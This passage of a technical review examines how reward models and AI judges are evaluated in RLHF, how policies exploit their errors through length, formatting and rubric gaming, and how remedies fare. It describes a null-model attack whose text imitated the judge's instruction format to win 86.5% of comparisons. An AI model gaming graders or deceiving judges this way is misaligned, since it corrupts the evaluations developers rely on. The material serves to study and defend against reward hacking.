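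The exact figures are uncertain because there were only nine policies. A correlation of 0.77 from nine points has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared at least 74 combinations of measure and category with the Arena scores. Even if none had predictive value, chance alone would produce about two correlations above 0.67 on average. The experiment is also an easy case for a fixed test, because every answer the reward models scored came from the starting model, and most of the training prompts, like the test votes, came from the Arena.

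### Why PPO is harder to predict

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared best-of-*n* with PPO in a simulation. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy as a fraction of the gain from optimising the gold reward directly.

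The proxy's accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-*n* and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to very different results.

If the proxy's errors were ordinary noise, accuracy would be enough to predict over-optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' noise model, the share of each gain in proxy reward that is real would be

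$$k = \cos^2(\pi a),$$

where $a$ is pairwise accuracy. (Wen, Lou and colleagues solve their version of this equation numerically, but it simplifies to this form.) An accuracy of 75% would mean that half of the gain is real, and an accuracy of 90% would mean that 90% of it is. Their best-of-*n* results include clear exceptions to this curve. With one gold model, gold reward hardly fell under heavy optimisation, whereas with another it fell for nearly every proxy, including some of similar accuracy. The errors therefore can't all have been ordinary noise.

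*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found an even larger difference between the two methods. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, partly because the correct answer has to outrank three wrong ones. A model that ranks the correct answer above each wrong one 92.5% of the time would rank it above all three only 79% of the time if its errors were independent.

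The team used 113 reward models to pick the best of sixteen answers to questions from seven other benchmarks, covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. The team also used 17 of the reward models to train policies with PPO. The lowest-scoring models produced worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality.

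Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly in PPO because they didn't match the policy. Performance dropped sharply when the policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, was trained with reward models built on a Llama Instruct model, even though the policy and the Instruct model both descend from Llama 3.1 8B. It also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Changing the KL penalty didn't remove the problem. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own policy instead of downloading the model. These results concern scores on standard benchmarks, not people's preferences.

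The most likely common cause is that fixed tests contain answers that the optimised policy no longer writes. Best-of-sixteen chooses among the starting policy's answers, which resemble those in a test. PPO moves the policy towards answers that score highly, and the test may contain few answers like them. Wen, Lou and colleagues found some support for this. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test compared very good answers with middling ones, while for best-of-*n* it worked better to compare middling answers with poor ones.

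Another of their results complicates the explanation. When they replaced the test's answers with ones written by the starting policy, the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-*n* and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO, a rise within the variation they report. Matching the test to the starting policy therefore doesn't reliably improve the correlation. But the replacement answers still came from before training. A better test would use answers from partly trained policies, as Stiennon and colleagues did when they tested ROUGE on summaries from feedback-trained models.

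### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still hardly improve the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using *reward variance*, the variance of the scores the reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers. An accurate reward model can have low reward variance because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are.

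The simplest kind of policy has a separate adjustable weight for each answer, and a softmax function turns the weights into probabilities. Reinforcement learning then changes the weight of answer $y$ at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's mean reward. If all the likely answers score close to the mean, every weight changes slowly. Razin and colleagues prove a similar result for language models that write one token at a time. The minimum time needed for a given improvement grows as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer.

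Suppose a policy gives three answers equally often, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Reward model A scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, which is the correct order. Reward model B scores them 1, 0 and 0.1, so it reverses the last two. At the start of training, true reward rises 45 times as fast with B as with A. Rescaling the rewards, which developers often do to make different models comparable, might not help. If both models give −1 to gibberish that the policy never writes, their scores already cover similar ranges, but nearly all of A's range separates the gibberish from the three answers, which doesn't matter for this policy.

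A different policy might write more varied answers, which reward model A could separate well. Razin and colleagues prove that the best reward model for one policy can therefore train another slowly, so no single leaderboard can rank reward models correctly for every developer. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy with higher reward variance sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward. Low reward variance could be one reason win rates stay flat without reward hacking, but in that case proxy reward should also rise slowly.

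More spread in reward scores helps only when it clearly separates better answers from worse ones. RewardBench 2 includes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and it penalises reward models that score one correct colour much higher than another.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some wrong scores even speed up learning. Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a useless one 50% of the time, with true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. By the formula above, the weight of the mediocre answer initially grows about 21 times as fast as that of the excellent one, because the policy gives it more often. The policy can then spend a long time giving mediocre answers. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0 avoids this, because only the excellent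 answer then scores above average.

Shang and colleagues also class errors on very unlikely answers as harmless, but their guarantee requires the answer's initial probability to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. An error that is harmless in a short run can therefore be serious in a longer one. This makes their result compatible with Gans's example, where an overrated answer with a starting probability of 2% eventually took over.

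For policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful errors usually predicted the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, but their correlation with those results was still sometimes weak.

### Agreement across prompts and within a prompt

Developers often check an AI judge by correlating its scores with human or other trusted scores over a large set of answers. This can be misleading because some prompts get better answers than others, so a judge that recognises only which prompts are easy will have a high correlation. Training and best-of-*n* use only the differences between answers to the same prompt, which such a judge can't detect.

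In this invented example, two judges score two answers to each of three prompts:

| | True quality | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, first answer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Easy prompt, second answer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Medium prompt, first answer | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Medium prompt, second answer | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Hard prompt, first answer | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Hard prompt, second answer | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
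| **Correlation with true quality** | | **0.92** | **0.20** |
| **Average quality of the answers chosen** | | **0.50** | **0.60** |

Judge A always picks the worse answer and Judge B always picks the better one, even though A looks excellent and B looks almost useless. Choosing at random would give an average quality of 0.55.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the same difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Llama models. The judge, GPT-5, scored each answer from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Differences between answers to the same prompt therefore contribute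 only about 0.06 of the 0.47 correlation.

When the judge selected one of four answers, the improvement over random choice was 21% of what perfect selection would have given. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. One reason it didn't do better was that it used only about twenty different scores, so 67% of pairs were tied and the choice between them was random.

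Landesberg also tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Overall correlation would have ranked these judges in nearly the right order, but it made each one look better at choosing answers than it was. Easy comparisons can exaggerate a judge's ability even more. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt in the main set, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the original four answers apart.

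Asking the judge to compare two answers directly, instead of scoring each separately, helped in some tests. On 7,000 pairs, it reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some of these pairs were very easy, which inflates both the 21.1% and the 61.2%. In a stricter test with four answers per prompt and a full set of comparisons, direct comparison did worse than separate scoring.

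The reference scores came from an earlier dataset and are only a proxy for quality, so these figures don't directly measure agreement with people. Landesberg also didn't train any policies, but Wen, Lou and colleagues' results, which include PPO, support the same conclusion. When they kept the total number of test answers fixed, tests with more answers per prompt generally predicted policy quality better than tests with more prompts.

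### How much of a gain is length?

Even a judge that distinguishes well between answers to the same prompt may do so for a bad reason, the best known being length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared answers of similar length from before and after PPO. Rewards had risen much less within each length group than overall, so most of the gain came from writing longer answers. They then trained policies with a reward based only on length, which reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF achieved over supervised fine-tuning. An AI judge was used to measure that improvement, so the result may partly reflect a preference for length that the judge shared with the reward models.

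AlpacaEval, the benchmark that compares every model with the same opponent, had this problem too. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues found that telling one model to be more concise or more verbose moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. They corrected for this by fitting a model of the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(a + b\,\tanh\!\big(\Delta L/s\big) + c_x\Big).$$

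Here $a$ is the general difference between the two language models, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $c_x$ adjusts for the prompt. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero. If $a$ and $c_x$ are zero and $b$ is 0.6, an answer one standard deviation longer than its opponent has a 61% chance of winning, which the correction reduces to 50%.

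The correction narrowed the range for the concise and verbose versions to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. But it estimates how the judge would have voted on hypothetical answers of equal length. If a model's answers are longer because they contain a necessary explanation, the correction may remove some of the credit for that explanation.

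In Frick and colleagues' benchmark, length was a tempting shortcut because it helped to predict people's votes, but it did not help to identify correct answers. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, prefers the longer answer, predicted 59.8% of people's votes on hard prompts, better than three of the nine reward models used for training did. On pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, it picked the correct one only 46% of the time, and only 31% of the time for programming problems.

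More recent results, such as the long answers produced by Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy, suggest that the problem remains. When Landesberg adjusted five judges' scores using answer length, their overall correlation with the reference scores rose by 38% on average, but their agreement about which of two answers was better fell by 3.7 percentage points. Length helped to break ties, but often in favour of the wrong answer.

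### A high win rate without an answer

Correcting for length doesn't protect a benchmark from other exploits. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues built a "null model" that returned the same text for every prompt. The text imitated the format of the judge's instructions, so that the judge failed to identify the answer it was supposed to evaluate. The null model reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

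No one would prefer these answers, so a high win rate from an AI judge doesn't guarantee any quality. But Zheng and colleagues designed the text to deceive the judge, so their result doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such an exploit. A developer can detect this one by reading a few answers, but is more likely to miss exploits that leave the answers looking normal, such as the invented statistics in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' reading experiment.

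### Judges that favour related models

AI judges also tend to favour answers they wrote themselves. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found this *self-preference* in GPT-4 and Llama 2 when the models judged summaries. The models also recognised their own summaries more often than chance. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing better made their self-preference stronger, which suggests that self-recognition contributes to self-preference.

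However, a judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* with mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks whose answers they could check. Stronger models often preferred their own answers because those answers were correct, but they still tended to prefer their own answers when those were wrong. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this harmful bias. For an essay or personal advice, there may be no way to tell whether the preference is deserved.

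AI judges can also favour models that learned from them, a bias called preference leakage. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained student models on text generated by larger models, had those larger models judge the students, and found that the judges favoured their own students. The same bias can arise if the judge and the model that generated the training text belong to the same family, or if one was trained from the other.

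Suppose student model A learned from model X and student model B from model Y. If X picks A's answers over B's 60% of the time and Y picks them 45% of the time, the winner depends on the judge. Using both judges reveals the disagreement, but using only X shows A winning with no sign of a problem. A developer who uses one AI model to write training answers, label preferences and measure the final win rate also has no second judge to reveal such a disagreement.

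Even AI judges from unrelated companies can make the same mistakes. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked several language models whether summaries were supported by their source articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict 89% of the time, while human annotators agreed with each other only 73% of the time. The language models' verdicts matched the human labels on 70% to 74% of summaries. Two judges in that range that agree 89% of the time must both differ from the human label on about 20% to 25% of summaries. If their errors were independent, both would differ from it on only 7% to 9%. Some of these shared differences may be due to wrong human labels rather than mistakes by the judges. Gehrmann also found that an older, smaller model trained specifically for this task matched the human labels better than any of the general-purpose judges.

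## Trials of remedies

Reward models and AI judges all make mistakes, so researchers have tried to make training less sensitive to these mistakes. A remedy can raise the policy's peak true quality or slow the decline afterwards. A slower decline is less useful, because a developer who can find the peak could stop training there. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty achieved little more than stopping early. But few developers can measure true quality often enough to find the peak, so a slower decline can still keep a run from producing a bad policy.

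A remedy may narrow the gap between proxy reward and true quality without improving the answers. Suppose ordinary training raises proxy reward by 3 points and true quality by 1, while training with the remedy raises proxy reward by 2 and true quality by 1. The gap between the gains falls from 2 points to 1, but true quality is the same. The useful comparison is between the best held-out scores with and without the remedy.

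### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models, usually trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. The policy can train on their average score, their lowest score, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier studies of ensembles. Coste and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking in gold-model experiments like those of Gao and colleagues. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that policies still exploited errors that all the reward models shared.

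An invented example shows how both can be true. Three reward models score three answers, and the penalty is the variance of their scores:

| Answer | Scores | Average | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense that one model overrates | 5.0, 1.0, 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.7 |
| Padded | 3.1, 3.0, 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Concise and better | 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

The penalty removes the nonsense. But all three models learned from the same raters to give padding high scores, so they give the padded answer similar scores. Its lead over the better answer then grows from 0.5 to about 0.7. Panels of AI judges with correlated errors have the same weakness.

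In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with several methods and recorded the largest improvement each achieved in a held-out reward model's score. Two reward-model ensembles peaked lower than plain PPO with one reward model, which reached 1.20. The ensemble average reached 0.94, and the average with a disagreement penalty reached 1.00.

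Ono and colleagues tested the ensemble's disagreement penalty in six settings. In all four summarisation settings, training with the penalty produced a lower win rate than ordinary training with a variant of GRPO. In the worst case, a 1-billion-parameter policy started with a 15.7% win rate against human-written summaries. Ordinary training raised this to 21.0%, while training with the penalty lowered it to 6.1%. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, ordinary training made both policies worse, while training with the penalty left them roughly unchanged.

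Both teams used ensembles as a baseline for their own methods, and neither repeated Coste and colleagues' experiment. Ono and colleagues used three smaller reward models to keep the total size the same, which probably made each one less accurate. The trials are good evidence that an ensemble can do worse than a single reward model, but weak evidence about how often it will.

### Retraining the reward model

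Raters can provide new information about the answers that optimisation favours by comparing answers from the current policy. Retraining the reward model on these comparisons can correct the scores of answers it overrated. An ensemble of reward models adds no such information.

Wolf and colleagues (2025) report that the gains diminish over repeated rounds. One likely reason is that each round leaves fewer errors to correct. Each round also needs new labels, which repeat the raters' mistakes.

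Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, try to avoid the cost of new labels. Their reward model receives the policy's internal activations for each answer as well as the text. After every policy update, they take the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and train the last layers of the reward model to score the two further apart. They also add a loss term meant to widen the differences between scores. But this term first divides the scores by their spread, so it can only favour patterns in which one answer stands out from the rest, not widen all the differences together.

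Because the reward model supplies its own labels, training can reinforce its errors. If it overrates padding, it labels the padded answer in the new pair as preferred, and the update strengthens that bias. The activations could counteract this if they contain information about quality that the original reward model missed, and there is some evidence that they do. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of test comparisons rose from 72.3% to 77.4% when it was trained alongside one policy and to 78.6% alongside another. When Huang and colleagues replaced the activations with random noise, the trained policy did worse than one from ordinary training.

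The method was added to RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares each answer with others to the same prompt. For a policy based on Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 34.5%, and the answers were about 8% shorter, so length doesn't explain the gain. On a summarisation task, another policy's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. A simpler version, which retrained only the scoring layer and ignored the activations, raised the AlpacaEval figure to 31.0% but lowered the summarisation figure to 66.9%, so self-labelled retraining can reduce win rates.

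All these win rates compare models from the end of training. If the ordinary runs peaked earlier and then declined, the method may only have reduced that decline. The training curves show higher rewards with the new method, but they can't show whether this happened, because the rewards come from the training evaluator, whose scale can shift as it is retrained.

### Distrusting fragile scores

In GRPO and its variants, a reward model that puts an answer on the wrong side of its group's average pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Ono and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and weight each score according to how easily the answer could change sides.

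A typical reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, $h_j$, and its final layer computes the score as a weighted sum of them. Let $A_j$ be the answer's lead over the group's average score and $\bar h$ the group's average list. A change of size $\epsilon$ in the final layer's weights can alter the lead by at most $\epsilon\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert$. The smallest change that reverses its sign is therefore

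$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert},$$

and training multiplies each lead by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$.

Suppose two answers lead by 0.5, but the first is at distance 1 from the group's average and the second at distance 5. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the first lead shrinks to 0.3 and the second becomes −0.5. An answer that is unlike the others therefore needs a larger lead. In the main runs with the 1-billion-parameter policy, $\epsilon$ was large enough to reverse the update for 40% of answers.

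That policy's win rate on summaries reached 60.0%, compared with 21.0% after ordinary training. Its final gold reward was also higher than the peak of the ordinary run, so even perfectly timed early stopping would not have matched it. This is the evidence needed to show that a remedy improves on early stopping, but it comes from a single setting. The other comparisons use final win rates, and the advantage was often smaller. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the method's win rate on summaries was 66.0%, compared with 66.9% for ordinary training and 78.3% for another remedy, which discourages unfamiliar answers.

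The gains were largest when the reward model was trained on little preference data, which fits the idea that the method protects against unreliable scores. The method did not remove the need for the KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues reduced $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.001, gold reward collapsed with or without the new method.

### Two kinds of pessimism

Robust optimisation prepares for the possibility that the scores are wrong. Suppose the reward model's scores for the answers to one prompt, $\hat r_i$, may contain errors that add up to as much as $\delta$ points. The standard approach chooses the policy with the best expected reward in the worst case, which means maximising

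$$\sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \delta\max_i \pi_i.$$

The worst case is always an error in the policy's most frequent answer. Spreading the policy's probability over many answers, even ones that the reward model scores low, can protect against this.

Wang and colleagues minimise *regret* instead. For any possible set of true scores, regret is how much more reward the best policy for those scores would have earned. Its worst case is

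$$\delta + \max_i(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i) - \sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i.$$

When three answers score 1, 0.8 and 0 and $\delta$ is 2, the standard approach gives each answer a third of the time. Minimising regret gives them 53%, 43% and 3% of the time, mostly splitting between the two that could plausibly be best. In training, the method takes the form of a bonus for answers that score well but that the policy rarely gives, and $\delta$ grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

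Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks every answer correctly, their method earns at least as much true reward as the standard one. This is limited reassurance, because with a correct ranking the best policy for a single prompt is to always give the top-scoring answer, and no hedging is needed.

Their experiment is more informative, because it reports the peak for every method, averaged over five runs:

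| Method | Peak held-out improvement |
|---|---|
| Regret optimisation, bonus shared among answers | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Regret optimisation, bonus given to one answer | 1.17 |
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | 1.00 |
| Penalty on unfamiliar answers | 0.96 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 |
| Reward model trained to discard irrelevant information | 0.87 |
| Standard robust optimisation | 0.79 |

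Six of the seven remedies peaked below plain PPO, including one version of Wang and colleagues' own method. Standard robust optimisation did worst, well below PPO. The successful version of their method raised the peak by 13% over GRPO, though they acknowledge that all the methods can deteriorate if the policy drifts too far. The policy was very small by current standards. The training and held-out reward models both came from the DeBERTa family, so they may share errors that would make the gain look larger than it is.

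### Hiding rubric criteria

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy for the problem that Mahmoud and colleagues documented, in which policies learn to score well with a weak rubric grader. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to questions from other benchmarks. The team didn't use the stronger judge for training because it costs about twenty times as much.

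Without any remedy, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72% over the whole run. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. By then the policy was writing repeated headings and lists of placeholders, and every answer ran to the length limit.

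Some of the rubrics reward specific wording. One question asks at what age children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Its rubric requires the answer to use two technical names for the injury at least twice each and to include the exact phrase "ligament laxity". A policy can learn to meet such criteria without giving a parent any more information.

Rubric Dropout hides a random share of the criteria whenever it computes a reward, and draws a new selection at each training step. All sixteen answers to a prompt face the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. Evaluation always uses the full rubric. The table gives the stronger judge's scores, in per cent, with no criteria hidden, about 30% hidden and about 50% hidden:

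| Subject and model size | Peak: none, 30%, 50% | Average over steps 400–600: none, 30%, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 31.2, 30.9, 31.5 | 28.2, 29.2, 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 27.9, 28.0, 28.8 | 23.2, 23.9, 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 19.8, 20.1, 19.8 | 16.3, 18.0, 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 67.5, 69.4, 69.8 | 50.4, 56.8, 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 63.2, 62.6, 63.4 | 41.6, 47.0, 43.7 |
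| Science, 1.7 billion | 50.3, 53.6, 52.3 | 34.4, 36.8, 37.8 |

Hiding criteria mainly reduced the decline after the peak. In medicine, no peak moved by more than 0.9 points. Two of the three science models peaked 2 to 3 points higher, but each peak is the best of about thirty evaluations in a single run, so luck could account for some of this gain. Late scores improved more, by up to 7 points in science. The largest science policy still lost 16.4 points after its peak with half the criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 with none hidden. The benefit persisted when Yang and colleagues extended the largest runs to two full passes through the data, so hiding criteria did more than briefly delay the decline.

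The medical gains may be noise. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria hidden, and its late average was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other. The policy trained with no criteria hidden averaged 23.2, so the largest medical gain in the table disappears in the repeat run. The difference between the two runs is also larger than any of the medical gains. The science gains for the largest model are about twice that difference, so they are less likely to be due to chance.

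Many rubrics contain near-duplicate criteria, which weakens the method. If two criteria test for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. *Block Dropout* groups similar criteria and hides each group as a unit. In six comparisons, it raised the late average by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The 2.8-point gain came from the medical policy that the team trained twice, and in the earlier pair of runs ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

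It is not obvious why hiding criteria should help. Dropout makes the reward for a one-criterion trick noisier but leaves its average size, relative to other rewards, unchanged. Suppose one answer beats its group's average by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. With half the criteria hidden at random, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first lead and 1 for the second. Dropout would hardly affect a template that satisfies many generic criteria at once. Yang and colleagues offer the added noise as an intuition for why dropout helps, not an established mechanism.

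Dropout also left most of the exploitation in place. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini credited about 87% of the medical criteria with or without dropout. The stronger judge rejected that credit on 41.5% of all criteria without dropout and on 37.9% when half the criteria were hidden. A better grader seems to help more, since it raised the peak HealthBench score in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs.

### What the trials have in common

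| Remedy | Training evaluator | Held-out evaluator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty (Wang and colleagues) | Several reward models | Larger reward model | Lower peak: 1.00, against 1.20 for PPO |
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty (Ono and colleagues) | Three smaller reward models | 8-billion-parameter reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano | Lower final win rate in four of six settings |
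| Real-Time Aligned Reward Model (Huang and colleagues) | Reward model updated during training | AlpacaEval 2 judge | Final win rate up from 28.4% to 34.5%; peak unknown |
| Advantage sign robustness (Ono and colleagues) | One reward model | 8-billion-parameter reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano | Higher than the ordinary peak in one setting; mixed final win rates elsewhere |
| Standard robust optimisation (Wang and colleagues) | One small reward model | Larger reward model | Lower peak: 0.79, against 1.20 for PPO |
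| Regret optimisation (Wang and colleagues) | One small reward model | Larger reward model | Higher peak: 1.43, against 1.27 for GRPO |
| Rubric Dropout, half hidden, 8 billion parameters (Yang and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini with part of the rubric | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full rubric | Medical peak unchanged, science peak 2.3 points higher; smaller decline in both |

Advantage sign robustness and regret optimisation improve the peak most clearly, but both teams chose their settings using a held-out evaluator. Ono and colleagues did this for every method they compared. Wang and colleagues also used the evaluator to estimate how large the reward model's errors were before training began. Neither evaluator directly rewarded the policy, but choosing the settings with the highest held-out score favours settings that happen to suit that evaluator. A third evaluator, not used in training or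 tuning, would be a fairer test.

Tuning these remedies in the same way requires a trusted evaluator, which a developer could also use to decide when to stop training. A remedy is therefore worth using only if it beats well-timed early stopping.

### When one bias replaces another

Some remedies target a known bias, most often length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that removing one bias from a reward can push the policy towards another. They also prove that developers can't detect this by scoring a fixed set of answers.

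Consider an invented reward model that favours both length and formatting:

$$r = q + aL + bF,$$

where $q$ is quality, $L$ is length and $F$ is the amount of formatting, such as bullet points and headings, all measured in standard deviations. Readers care only about quality. A developer has a fixed set of test answers in which the three are unrelated. The developer measures the length bias and subtracts $aL$. On the test set, the corrected score no longer favours long answers and predicts quality better than before.

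The effect on the policy depends on the answers it tends to write. If the features of the reference policy's answers are jointly normal, optimisation with a KL penalty shifts the average of any feature $X$ by $\mathrm{Cov}(X,r)/\beta$. Subtracting $aL$ from the reward therefore changes that average by

$$-\frac{a}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,L),$$

with the covariance taken over the reference policy's answers. If $a$ equals $\beta$, length falls by one standard deviation, as the developer intended. The table shows what else happens for four different reference policies.

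| Correlation of length with formatting | Correlation of length with quality | Change in formatting | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 | Better answers, but a stronger formatting bias |
| −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.3 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

A negative correlation between length and formatting could come from a policy that writes either long paragraphs or short bulleted lists. Without the reward for length, which had favoured paragraphs, the policy shifts towards lists because they earn the reward for formatting.

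All four cases have the same test set and the same scores before and after the correction. The developer therefore cannot distinguish the cases with any statistic computed from this data, even knowing the true quality of every test answer. Lamparth and colleagues prove this in general with a similar construction, in which only the reference policy changes. Their proof covers pairwise accuracy and every other score from a fixed benchmark.

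They also tested a length penalty by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO against a reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens, with four runs at each level. Raising the penalty from 0 to 8 points shortened answers from an average of 204 tokens to 170. It also lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, from 56% to 41%, while the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left factual accuracy and confidence at their original levels, so the penalty caused the loss of accuracy and the rise in confidence.

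It is less certain whether this was substitution. Lamparth and colleagues' definition covers any case in which true quality fails to improve and another unwanted feature shifts, whether or not the shift caused the harm. Here a small rise in confidence accompanied a large fall in accuracy. The penalty could have lowered accuracy directly by discouraging useful reasoning, which would be closer to overcorrection.

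Lamparth and colleagues also tested whether length is linked to sycophancy, using 14,375 model responses to posts by people whom Reddit readers had judged to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, so a length penalty could indirectly favour them. In the training experiment, however, the penalty did not significantly change sycophancy.

A fixed test can mislead even about the bias it targets. One published correction estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, and the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers. But best-of-*n* and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, and among those the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of these models, the link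 with length was stronger than before.

### Evidence that would certify a remedy

To certify a remedy, a developer has to optimise one policy with it and one without it, then compare their answers. Best-of-*n* or a short training run may be enough optimisation. The comparison needs a measure of true quality and measures of other features that the policy might exploit. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a reference policy from another model family. In the length-and-format example, the developer would count bullet points as well as words.

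The developer should also report the spread of scores before and after the correction. A correction that shrinks the differences between scores has the same effect as a stronger KL penalty, so the policy may look better only because it has moved less from its starting point. Comparing the full quality curves with and without the correction, using several runs of each, would show whether the correction raises peak quality or only weakens optimisation.

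Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reported everything needed to show that the correction had succeeded. Twelve found better quality after optimisation but did not report whether other biases had grown.

Even a complete test covers only the features the developer thought to measure, and its result depends on the evaluator used as a proxy for true quality. If that evaluator, like the reward model, gives higher scores to answers with bullet points, a policy that now writes shorter answers with more bullet points will appear to have improved.

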